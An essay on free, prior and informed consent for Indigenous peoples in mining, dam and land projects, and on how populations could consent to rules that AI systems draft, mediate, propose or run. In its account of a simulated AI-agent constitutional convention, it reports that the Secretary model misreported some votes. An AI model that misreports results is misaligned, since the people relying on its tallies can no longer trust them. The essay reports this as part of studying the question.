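# Consent to rules proposed by AI: lessons from free, prior and informed consent in mining, dams and land projects

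## Free, prior and informed consent and where it applies

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the standard that Indigenous peoples should agree to projects or laws that affect them before these go ahead. Consent meets the standard when a people gives it without pressure, before the decision, with adequate information, and through institutions it has chosen. Most experience with FPIC comes from mines, dams and land deals, but the main international text also covers legislation and administrative rules. That text is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The record of FPIC is therefore relevant to the newer question of how a population could consent to rules that an AI system drafts, proposes or runs.

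Around 400 million Indigenous people live in some 90 countries, according to *Free Prior and Informed Consent*, a 2016 manual that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization wrote with six aid organisations for people who run projects. They make up about 5 percent of the world's population and 15 percent of its poor. No single definition fits all Indigenous peoples, but such a group usually identifies itself as Indigenous, has old ties to a particular territory, chooses to maintain a distinct culture, and has experienced subjugation or dispossession. A people can qualify even if its national government does not recognise it.

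### The four words

"Free" rules out coercion, intimidation, manipulation and bribery. According to FAO, it also means that the community sets the timetable, the place and the way of deciding, so a deadline imposed by a company makes consent less free. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, holds in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) that consultation must not restrict a people's access to services and rights it already has. For example, a village cannot refuse a mine freely if it expects to lose its clinic as a result.

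FAO also excludes "rewards", even though UN guidance expects agreements to include a share of the benefits. The sensible reading is that a people may negotiate for revenue as a term of the agreement, but paying a leader to sign invalidates the consent. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart.

"Prior" means before any decision that lets the proposal proceed. The UN Expert Mechanism wants Indigenous peoples involved while a project is still a concept or a design, and given enough time to use their own procedures. By this measure, a company that already has its licence when it first approaches them is too late. British Columbia's mining registry became a test of how early "prior" has to be.

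For consent to be informed, people need to know the size, pace and duration of a project, whether it can be reversed, the reasons for it, the area it affects, the compensation on offer and all the harm it could do. FAO adds that they should know the consequences of giving or refusing consent. The information has to reach everyone, including people in remote places, in a language and format they understand and with enough time to verify it. Because a mine's impact assessment can be hard for anyone to understand, the UN Expert Mechanism also calls for Indigenous institutions to have money and technical help, on terms that leave them independent.

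"Consent" is a collective decision that a people makes by its own customs, whether by consensus or by majority. The decision can be yes, no, or yes with conditions. Consent must be stated explicitly, so silence does not count as a yes. Approval of a plan that others have already settled does not count either. FAO describes a case in which a government asked an organisation to bring seeds, tools and other help to several areas after a flood, including one inhabited by Indigenous people. When technical officers raised FPIC, the project manager replied that the matter was closed because the region's administrative authority had agreed. The officers had to explain that an administrator's letter could not replace presenting the terms to the community in its own language and waiting for its answer.

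### A right of peoples

Unlike a patient's consent to surgery, FPIC belongs to a people as a whole, and no member can exercise it alone. The UN Expert Mechanism bases this on the wording of UNDRIP, which names individuals in some articles but not in those on FPIC. Collective consent also matters in practice where a people holds land in common, because a company that could collect consent one household at a time might acquire territory that the community would never have agreed to give up.

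The case for giving the right to FPIC to Indigenous peoples, rather than to every village next to a mine, rests partly on self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status and development. The two main human rights covenants recognise self-determination for all peoples, and article 3 of UNDRIP affirms it for Indigenous peoples. FPIC is one way to put it into practice where land and resources are at stake.

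FPIC is also partly a response to past land seizures. Colonial powers justified taking land with doctrines of discovery and conquest, which treated Indigenous peoples as inferior and unable to own it. In 1997 the UN committee against racial discrimination called on states to take no decision directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights and interests without their informed consent, and to take steps to return lands taken without it. Article 28 of UNDRIP also gives Indigenous peoples a right to redress for land that others took, used or damaged without FPIC.

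States have often dishonoured treaties that required consent, such as the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, between the United States and the Oceti Sakowin (Sioux), and Treaty No. 6 of 1876, between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations. Brilman's *Consenting to Dispossession* argues that since colonial times consultation and consent have made dispossession appear valid. In her view they are permissive ideas that enable harmful activities more readily than they prevent them, though she grants that they help Indigenous peoples in their advocacy. Her argument does not refute FPIC, and I think most of its defenders would accept the history. But it does make a signed agreement weak evidence of free consent on its own, since a signature can also be used to make a taking look legitimate.

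The charity ActionAid regards FPIC as a tool for protecting all affected communities, and FAO recommends its principles for local communities as good practice. In international law, however, FPIC remains a specific right of Indigenous peoples.

### The treaty and the declaration

Free, prior and informed consent rests mainly on two international texts. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), from 1989, is a treaty that binds the 24 states that have ratified it, 14 of them in Latin America. UNDRIP is a resolution of the UN General Assembly. It lacks the binding force of a treaty but has far wider support, having passed by 144 votes to four, as the environmental news site Dialogue Earth reported.

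| Provision | Subject | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| ILO 169, article 6(2) | Laws and administrative measures that may affect the peoples directly | Consult in good faith, "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent" |
| ILO 169, article 16(2) | Relocation, as an exceptional measure | Obtain "free and informed consent"; failing that, follow procedures in national law |
| UNDRIP, article 10 | Relocation | Carry out no relocation without FPIC and agreement on fair compensation |
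| UNDRIP, article 19 | Laws and administrative measures that may affect the peoples | Consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" FPIC, before adopting the measure |
| UNDRIP, article 29(2) | Storage or disposal of hazardous materials on their land | Ensure that none takes place without FPIC |
| UNDRIP, article 32(2) | Projects affecting their lands or resources, mining and water projects in particular | Consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, before approving the project |

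The strength of the consent requirement varies between provisions. Article 10 of UNDRIP makes consent a condition of relocation. The ILO treaty also requires consent for relocation, but then lets the state proceed without it under the state's own procedures. Articles 19 and 32(2) of UNDRIP require states to consult in order to obtain consent, but don't specify what follows if the people refuse. Governments and courts have disagreed about this since UNDRIP was adopted.

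Article 19 extends FPIC beyond construction sites to "legislative or administrative measures", meaning rules, including those that are not specifically about Indigenous peoples. The UN Expert Mechanism notes that a law for everyone may affect Indigenous peoples in ways that it does not affect others. The heavier and more direct the effect on a people's rights, lands or survival, the stronger the case for requiring consent and not only consultation, so not every tax bill needs Indigenous consent. Assessing the effect starts with the people's own view, because they may recognise harms that the state has missed.

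In January 2018 a federal court in the Brazilian state of Amazonas ruled that any law or development plan affecting the Waimiri Atroari people requires their FPIC. In two cases, Norway's Supreme Court cited the role of the Sami Parliament, the Sami people's elected assembly, to support its view that national legislation met international standards. In one of these, the Sara case, the court counted the parliament's participation in the law's favour even though the parliament had not consented. The UN Expert Mechanism worries that such reasoning will discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. It also finds it ironic that some states have written their consultation laws without consulting Indigenous peoples.

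Article 19 applies regardless of who drafted the measure. A regulation that a ministry adopts from an AI system's draft is still an administrative measure, so the duty to seek consent already applies if it affects an Indigenous people. Other people are not entitled to FPIC, though they can cite it as a precedent.

### Dams, lenders and mining companies

Before UNDRIP existed, the World Commission on Dams had given FPIC a place in development planning. The World Bank and the World Conservation Union set up the commission, which launched its report, *Dams and Development*, in November 2000. According to River Resource Hub's *A Blue–Ribbon Report That Made a Difference*, the commission estimated that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people, most of whom became poorer in the process. *Dams and Development* credited dams with considerable benefits but found that in too many cases displaced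 people, downstream communities, taxpayers and the environment had paid "an unacceptable and often unnecessary price".

The first recommendation of the World Commission on Dams was that key decisions should have public acceptance, and that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) should guide the process where a project affects Indigenous or tribal peoples. *From Dams to Development Justice* (Cariño and Colchester, 2010) credits the commission with helping to establish FPIC as best practice in development. The European Union required hydropower projects that sold carbon credits on its market to respect the commission's framework. But the dam industry, many dam-building governments and the World Bank, which had helped to start the inquiry, objected that the approach was too slow and complicated, as Dialogue Earth reported.

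A commission can only recommend, whereas a lender can attach conditions to its money. The World Bank Group's insurer of foreign investments wrote one such condition in MIGA's *Performance Standard 7* (2007), but it called for free, prior and informed *consultation*. Consent came five years later with IFC's *Performance Standard 7* (2012), the rules of the International Finance Corporation, the group's arm for lending to and investing in private companies. Under the 2012 text, a company that takes IFC money must obtain FPIC in these circumstances:

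- the project would harm land or natural resources that Indigenous peoples traditionally own or customarily use;
- it would unavoidably relocate them from such land;
- it would unavoidably and significantly affect cultural heritage essential to their identity or to their cultural, ceremonial or spiritual life;
- it would put their knowledge or other heritage to commercial use.

Where IFC does not require FPIC, the company must still carry out informed consultation and participation with affected Indigenous peoples. IFC's definition of FPIC is also less demanding than the UN's. The company and the community negotiate in good faith, and the company documents the process they accepted and the agreement they reached, so the party that wants the project compiles the proof of consent. Consent does not have to be unanimous and can stand even when groups within the community explicitly disagree.

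Other lenders followed. The 2013 edition of the Equator Principles, a risk framework that 80 financial institutions had adopted, requires FPIC for projects with adverse impacts on Indigenous peoples. Salcito (2020), in *FPIC at the IFC*, counted 2,116 IFC projects over eight years and found that IFC had applied its Indigenous peoples standard to 29 of them, or 1.4 percent. At most four had led to a documented FPIC process that the communities accepted. The standard requires consent in only some of the projects it covers, so four out of 29 is not quite a success rate. The small number of projects to which IFC applied the standard may be more worrying. Salcito also found projects that had bypassed FPIC and then faced ombudsman complaints, protests and lawsuits, which suggests that some projects should have been subject to the requirement but were not.

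Mining and oil companies have also made commitments. The UN Expert Mechanism cites a finding by the charity Oxfam that more companies in these industries adopted FPIC policies between 2012 and 2015, and some have written their own protocols. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative for businesses, advises its members not to go ahead with a project once Indigenous peoples have withheld consent. Companies act partly out of self-interest, since by some estimates a work stoppage at a mine or oil project can cost more than $1 million a day. In Canada, First Nations signed formal agreements on impacts and benefits for 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015, though sometimes for projects they did not want and believed they could not stop. Many current guidelines are vague about when consultation should begin and what happens if consent is not given.

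### The steps of a process

There is no single procedure that everyone must follow. Peoples in at least ten countries of the Americas have written protocols that set out whom outsiders must consult, when and how. The UN Expert Mechanism holds that state or company guidelines should not override these protocols. FAO sets out a typical sequence of steps for project staff who have no such protocol to follow.

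The process begins with finding out who the project could affect, including people a census can easily miss, such as herders who cross the area for part of the year or neighbours who use the same river. Staff then approach the people's own governing bodies, ask who represents them, and explain who the staff work for. Together they map who uses which parts of the land, under what customary rights, and which places, such as burial grounds, are off limits.

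Disclosure comes next and takes more than one meeting. Staff present the project in the local language and in a form that suits the audience, such as radio or pictures, and return as questions come up. They also have to make clear that "no" and "we don't know" are acceptable answers.

The outsiders then withdraw so that people can deliberate in private, with advice from independent lawyers or scientists if they want it. When twelve village councils in India's Niyamgiri hills considered a bauxite mine in 2013, the Supreme Court ordered the mine's backers to stay away from the meetings. The UN Expert Mechanism advises Indigenous peoples to settle beforehand how they will decide and what level of support will count as consent, which makes the result harder to dispute.

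The community may decide by a vote, a show of hands, a signature before a witness or a binding ceremony. If it refuses, staff may ask why and whether different terms would change its answer, but the community can decline to reopen the matter. If it consents, the parties put the agreement in writing. A full agreement names the signatories and states how the community chose them, describes the project and its likely effects, and sets out compensation, benefits, a complaints procedure and terms for withdrawing consent. It should also record dissenting opinions. A general statement of approval that omits later phases of the project does not meet the UN Expert Mechanism's standard.

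Monitoring lasts as long as the project does. Community members help choose what to measure and how, and independent reviewers may check the results. FAO also recommends that the agreement require the project to halt operations in the area while the parties resolve a dispute.

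## How AI systems draft, propose and run rules today

AI systems can take part in rule-making in four ways, and a population's chance to refuse a rule differs between them. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from text and write new text on request. Officials already use them to draft rules, then adopt or change the drafts. Researchers have also used them as mediators that write statements for a group to vote on, though so far mainly in experiments. AI systems have proposed rules on their own initiative only in simulations, though one government plans to have them do so. The fourth way is running rules, which means setting or applying them without a human decision in each case. Ordinary software has applied rules this way for years, but governments are only now writing the law for AI systems that might do it.

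### Drafting text that officials adopt

Legislators began using chatbots soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2023, New York state legislator Clyde Vanel used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to rental agreements, and Congressman Ro Khanna drafted parts of a federal bill with ChatGPT. In 2024, Arizona legislator Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT to draft part of a bill on political deepfakes, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). In each case, an elected politician put their name to the text and needed colleagues to pass it.

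In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to help draft regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, among other things, and a complex one can take years to write. According to department records and interviews with six employees, officials wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, then send the draft to the White House office that reviews regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He added that the department wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good.

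At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 department employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Using a topic from the audience, he produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency publishes to invite public comment on a planned rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the legally binding part, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The demonstration was therefore poor evidence that Gemini could write a rule. By then, however, the department had also used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

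The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 attorneys, so fewer experts remained to catch a model's mistakes. Federal rules must also rest on reasoned decision-making. If officials choose an outcome and then have a model generate the justification, the published reasons may not be their actual reasons.

In an AI policy dated 26 August, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since required a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. Parts of the department can apply for a waiver if they have a compelling business reason. The policy's rule on records may matter more to anyone who wants to contest a regulation, because the department automatically destroys generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first archive anything that counts as an official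 record, but someone who reads a proposed rule two months after its drafting may still be unable to find out what officials asked the model to write.

Human review also takes time that reviewers may not have. In the US House of Representatives, the Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into legally workable text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced. That Congress ended in January 2025, so the figure mostly reflects the office's workload before AI drafting became routine.

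The evidence on AI comes from Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials. Congressional staff and outside groups now write drafts with Claude and ChatGPT, and one person who has advised the office said its lawyers take longer to fix these drafts than to write the bills from scratch. This is a single anonymous estimate, but it is plausible because small errors in the drafts can change what a law does. The office had 78 attorneys in 2025, many more than a few years earlier, but 58 percent had less than a decade of service.

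The United Arab Emirates intends to use AI across the whole legislative process. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and a database that will link federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The government expects AI to speed up lawmaking, from research and drafting to enactment, by as much as 70 percent, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. It seems to have tempered that forecast since. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that an official white paper put legislative coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law".

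In December 2026 the UAE cabinet issued a decree-law on AI in federal bodies. It requires human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* reports that AI systems may support analysis and draft recommendations but may not exercise discretion that belongs to a federal body. The amount of oversight depends on the risks and on the system's autonomy, so human review could mean a close reading of one document and a spot check of another.

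California voters may get to decide whether AI can replace human decision-making in lawmaking. In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a member of the state Assembly, announced a constitutional amendment that would prohibit this and invalidate any law made that way. It would not ban all AI drafting, and legislators could still use AI for research and analysis.

Krell did not explain how anyone would establish this, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that such a prohibition needs to be precise about what it forbids. That is hard partly because lobbyists already write bills that legislators adopt almost unchanged. A legislator who passes a lobbyist's draft without reading it gives up as much judgment as one who does the same with a chatbot's draft. The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers before going to voters.

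### Writing statements for a group to vote on

An AI mediator writes for the people who disagree, and they judge its text themselves. The best-tested example is the Habermas Machine, which a team led by Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five. A round dealt with one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and took about 15 minutes:

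1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate group statements, for example 32, which combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and passes on the most successful candidates.
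4. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and a real election under the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system generates and selects revised statements in the light of the critiques, and the participants rank those too.
6. The participants choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

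The Habermas Machine's voting rule prevents similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose ten of the 32 statements support a voting age of 16 in nearly the same words. If each person could vote for only one statement, supporters might divide their votes among the ten and lose to a less popular position.

To compare the Habermas Machine with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 six-person groups as the mediator and promised that person a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they had no critique phase in which to improve their statements. The result therefore shows that the task is hard for ordinary people, but not how the system would compare with an experienced mediator.

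The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version to the first 64 to 68 percent of the time. Their views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares for and against a position, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read one another's opinions. But views also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so private mediation in general may explain the convergence more than AI does.

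In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29 percent of members. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques, more than their proportional share. But the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. A small community could therefore have its objections well represented in the text and still lose the vote.

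The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023 with 200 people representative of the UK population. No law or policy depended on the outcome. Support rose from 60 to 75 percent for reducing the number of people in prison and from 39 to 51 percent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, but views on Brexit did not change.

The design is incomplete as a way of obtaining consent. Participants could say they disagreed with every statement, but they ranked only the system's own candidates, and one of these always won. Someone who prefers one wording to another has not agreed to be bound by either. The process also falls short of informed consent. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. The virtual assembly left out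 the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, discusses the problem that the simulated election will unfairly favour people whose preferences the second model predicts more accurately. This could disadvantage people who write in non-standard English. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that a different system's predictions were better for younger, liberal and more educated participants. One remedy would be to show people their predicted votes so that they can correct mistakes.

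Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a whole population. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then repeating the process among clusters of tables. People could inspect the statements at every level. Without these stages, it would be hard to check whether a statement for 1,000 people reflected their opinions or included some the model had made up. A large group might also get a bland statement that nobody objects to because it commits them to very little.

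Others doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, even as Habermas understood it. The objection has some force for consent, since a people with good reason to refuse a project does not need help finding common ground with its proponent.

There is also some evidence that people take dissent less seriously when an AI system relays it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Korean participants in groups of three seniors and one junior, who held the minority view. In one version, an AI system paraphrased the junior's private objections and posted them anonymously. The seniors discounted the messages because they thought a machine had produced them, and the juniors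 felt ignored.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) covers the same two designs and reports that juniors were generally happier when the AI system posted its own counterarguments. The corporate decisions were simulated, so the result may not carry over to politics. It is still a reason for caution if a ministry plans to hear a community's objections only through an AI summary.

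Some researchers would also have AI represent the participants. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediators save work for the mediator, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks AI could extend structured dialogue from dozens of people to tens of thousands, but that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern it.

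In the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a research model on the principles with broad support. Participants could vote against a principle, but not on whether the company should build or release a model.

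### Proposing rules

No government yet seems to have adopted a rule that an AI system proposed unprompted. The UAE's plan comes closest. Its prime minister said the new system would track the daily effects of laws through large-scale data and "regularly suggest updates to our legislation", the Dubai Media Office reported. The cabinet would still decide on each update, but the system would set part of the government's agenda by continually picking out laws for revision.

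In the fullest experiment, reported in *Can AI agents make law?* (October 2026), Ricaud and Galushko had AI agents draft a constitution for a nation of AI agents in a virtual world. They ran 40 sessions in April 2026 with six families of language models. A single model played all the characters in a session: a neutral Secretary, five debaters such as an Idealist and a Libertarian, and in half of the sessions an authoritarian opponent called the Hegemon. The debaters proposed articles separately, reacted to the pooled proposals and made final arguments. The Secretary then wrote the constitution, and the debaters voted on every clause.

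The sessions produced 627 clauses, many of them competent adaptations of human law. Of the 40 constitutions, 38 had rules on ending an agent and 35 had rules on consent to an agent's modification. One model reproduced the European Union's legal definition of consent to data processing almost word for word. But no clause dealt with whether consent still binds an agent after a modification has turned it into a different agent. Of the 86 clauses on termination, 27 required something like due process without naming anyone to judge the case.

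Humans appeared in only 13 of the constitutions, probably in large part because the brief described them as visitors to a world that AI agents owned. This shows how much the result depends on who writes the brief.

The votes are a poor model of consent. The Hegemon, a character whose purpose was to oppose, voted for every provision in two of the six model families. The Secretary misreported some votes. The Global Digital Rights Expert always proposed first because its file came first alphabetically. As a result, it supplied 36 percent of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a source, more than twice the share of any other character.

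These constitutions did not bind any human community or working AI agents. Humans chose the subject, the characters and the procedure, so the agents were not acting on their own initiative. Ricaud and Galushko describe the method as an aid to human lawmaking, not an autonomous process. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. Better ones may handle unfamiliar legal problems in more depth, but someone would still have to decide what they should debate.

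### Running rules

A self-executing rule, which software applies without a human decision in each case, does not need AI. In the United States, for example, an algorithm ranks patients waiting for a donated kidney. In the early 2000s people objected that the system might discriminate against the elderly and neglect medical urgency. After many rounds of consultation with patients, experts and advocates, a new algorithm took ten variables into account, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years, as Tessler and colleagues recount, whereas the US Department of Transportation's target for a complete draft was 30 days.

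The UAE's decree-law lets federal bodies use AI in their legal functions and decisions without amending each separate law, but it isn't evidence that any AI system already decides cases alone. The ban on exercising discretion seems to leave room for decisions that involve none, such as whether an applicant is above a fixed age limit. Al Amir reports that anyone who faces a decision with legal consequences must be told of any substantive part AI played in preparing it, and keeps the right to object and ask for a review.

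Justin Ubert of the US Federal Transit Administration predicted in January 2026 that people would eventually fall back into an oversight role and monitor "AI-to-AI interactions", according to ProPublica. But none of the governments described here has authorised an AI system to set a binding rule by itself.

### Where the affected people could say no

AI drafting does not change the formal opportunities to refuse a rule. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, some of which may now be AI-generated, but it can adopt the rule despite objections. Opponents can then challenge it in court. Voters can remove a legislator at the next election but cannot stop the bill. If Krell's amendment reaches the ballot, Californians will be able to vote directly on AI's place in lawmaking, though a "no" vote would leave current practice unchanged. These opportunities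 may become less useful as drafting speeds up, because a department that needs 20 minutes for a draft can publish proposals faster than a small community can read them.

In mediation, participants can rate a statement poorly, criticise it or leave. The rest of the population would need a separate vote before the statement became a rule, and none of the experiments included one. People represented by an AI would also need a way to see and revoke what it had agreed to.

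People have nothing to refuse until an official takes up a rule that an AI system has proposed. In the UAE, the cabinet decides whether to do so, and the national assembly only advises. Residents could therefore object to an AI-suggested law but not block it.

When software runs a rule, people's opportunity to object comes later than when AI drafts or proposes one. A person can appeal after a decision, but a successful appeal may correct only that case and leave the rule in force for everyone else. To refuse the rule itself, the population would have to act before the software starts or have the power to switch it off.

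## What makes consent operative

Consent is operative if an arrangement takes effect only when the community agrees, and if the community could in fact have refused. The term is coined here and is not established in law or philosophy.

One of these conditions can hold without the other. A statute might make a mining licence void unless the nearest village votes for it, while the district governor warns that villages that vote against mines lose their bus service. The vote is legally binding, but the villagers are not free to vote no. Another village may be free to vote against a mine without being punished, but the ministry has already licensed the mine and no one acts on the vote.

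The test is narrower than FPIC. A people could hold a decisive vote, face no penalty for refusing, and still agree based on a bad impact assessment. Its consent would be operative but not informed. The test concerns what happens after a refusal, which articles 19 and 32(2) of UNDRIP leave open.

### A power to change what others may do

Whether Ben borrows Ana's bicycle or steals it depends on her consent. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, uses this contrast between borrowing and stealing to show how much consent can change. Philosophers call consent a normative power, meaning an ability to change people's rights and duties by an act intended to do so.

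According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a commentary on the American philosopher's work, Simmons defines consent as granting someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz put more weight on belief. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* sets out his account, in which people consent when they do something believing that it will change another's normative situation, that it will do so because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way.

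Neither definition mentions liking the result. It is also not obvious that a private decision is enough. Suppose a traveller decides to give up her suitcase and leaves it at an airport, where a stranger who knows nothing of her decision takes it. Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* to explain why they require an outward act as well as a mental one. On their view, it follows that only another outward act can withdraw consent. The outward act matters even more for a community, which has no single mind to consult and whose members may disagree.

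High approval ratings are not consent. Suppose a city has an AI system set its bus fares without asking anyone, and a survey later finds that 85 percent of residents are satisfied. The system would have set the same fares even if the survey had found most of them dissatisfied.

Many social scientists, following the sociologist Max Weber, treat people's belief in a regime's authority as what makes the regime legitimate. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, objects that a claim that a state is legitimate should be about the state and its rights, but this account makes it mostly about the feelings of its subjects. He also objects that if loyalty were enough, a state could add to its legitimacy by indoctrination. This second objection matters in practice wherever the body that wants a rule can also shape what people hear about it.

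Song's *Legitimacy as Affirmation* defends a view closer to Weber's, that citizens create political obligations and give the state its right to rule through a certain kind of affirmation, which must be voluntary. Even if Song is right about states, we can't tell from this affirmation whether a "no" would have stopped a particular measure.

### Other things that pass for consent

Consultation requires the proponent to listen. In South Africa, a company cannot get a mining licence until it has shown that it consulted the communities that use the land (Townsend and Townsend, 2020, *Consultation, Consent, and the Silencing of Indigenous Communities*). Even if a community objected at every meeting, those meetings could give the company the evidence of consultation it needs.

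Acquiescence is going along with a decision that others have made. In *Of the Original Contract*, the philosopher David Hume gave the example of the Revolution of 1688, which changed the succession to the English throne. By his count, a majority of seven hundred men decided the matter for nearly ten million people. Hume did not doubt that most of the ten million acquiesced willingly, but he asked whether they had been given any choice, since the new government punished those who refused to submit.

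Tacit consent is agreement that people give through conduct rather than words. John Locke, the English philosopher whose *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) derived political power from the consent of the governed, applied the idea so broadly that he took a person's "very being" within a government's territory to express submission to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007). Raz's example of a park shows why being in a place does not by itself express consent to its rules. A notice at the gate may say that everyone who enters must keep the rules, but people usually walk in to enjoy themselves, with no thought of taking on an obligation.

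Tacit consent can be real. Hume thought its truest case was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. Someone who clicks "I agree" to use software looks a little like Hume's foreigner, but Singh points out that people accept such terms because they are complicated and not open to negotiation.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if someone asked them under suitable conditions. Immanuel Kant treated the original contract as an idea for judging whether a state is legitimate, not as an event. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The Habermas Machine's simulated election predicts how participants would vote, so it could yield only hypothetical consent, however accurate the predictions. If a drafter skipped the real vote to save time, the participants would not have made a decision.

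Ratification is approval of something that already exists. The people of Madadeni, in the South African province of Mpumalanga, learned of an opencast coal mine on their traditional land only after the company had its licence and had begun digging up their farmland. They fought the mine. But even if they had voted for it, they could no longer have kept the farmland as it was, so they would have been choosing between a mine with compensation and a mine without it.

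### The passenger and the bad alternative

Hume rejected the argument that people consent to a government by living in its country. He imagined a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and wakes at sea, where he can leave only by jumping overboard and drowning. Hume thought it absurd to say that the man freely consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard. He thought the same of a poor peasant who stays in his country because he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages.

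The passenger's consent fails both parts of the test for being operative. The captain commands the ship whether or not the passenger agrees, and refusing would kill him. He may still have excellent reasons, other than his consent, to obey the captain in a storm.

The philosopher Harry Beran proposed that states formally ask their members to accept an obligation to obey the law. Those who declined could emigrate, secede with like-minded people or move to a territory reserved for dissenters. Critics doubt that these options would make acceptance truly voluntary. They are surely right in the case of a people whose claim is to one particular valley, because leaving would mean giving up that valley.

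Hume adds that conduct can imply consent only where a person believes that the matter depends on their choice. If nobody has told a community that it has a legal right to refuse a dam, it is hard to argue that the community could actually have refused.

Consent is harder to judge when someone agrees only because the alternative is worse. A patient who agrees to an operation because she will otherwise die has consented, so a terrible alternative does not by itself invalidate consent. The deciding factor seems to be who created the alternative. The surgeon did not cause the illness, but a government that announces it will flood the valley anyway and pay less to those who hold out has made refusal worse in order to obtain agreement. The First Nations that signed agreements for mines they believed they could not stop were in a similar position. They may have negotiated good terms, but they did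 not decide whether there would be a mine.

Rollo (2018) argues in *Imperious Temptations* that mutual consent in Canada requires the state to accept that Indigenous communities have a right to refuse, and to stop drawing them into "unconscionable bargains", which they would not otherwise see as reasonable, fair or equitable.

One test of whether consent is operative compares the community's position after a refusal with the position it would have had if nobody had made the proposal. If refusing leaves it worse off, its consent is not operative. The test gives a doubtful answer when a government has neglected a region for thirty years and a mining company then offers to build a village school. Refusing leaves the village no worse off than before, so its consent seems to pass. But the state arguably owed the village a school already, and if it also wants the mine, it would be benefiting from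 its own neglect. In that case, it seems fairer to compare the village's position after a refusal with the position it was entitled to.

### When "no" is an opening bid

A community may also refuse plainly, through the right people, and have the other side treat its refusal as the start of a negotiation. Townsend and Townsend analyse this as a form of silencing. They start from the philosopher J.L. Austin's distinction between three things a speaker does with words. Someone who calls out "There's a wolf" produces a meaningful sentence (a locutionary act), warns a friend (an illocutionary act) and, if all goes well, gets the friend to run (a perlocutionary act). The warning succeeds only if the friend recognises it as a warning. Austin called this recognition uptake. Others can unjustly block a speaker or a group at each of these levels.

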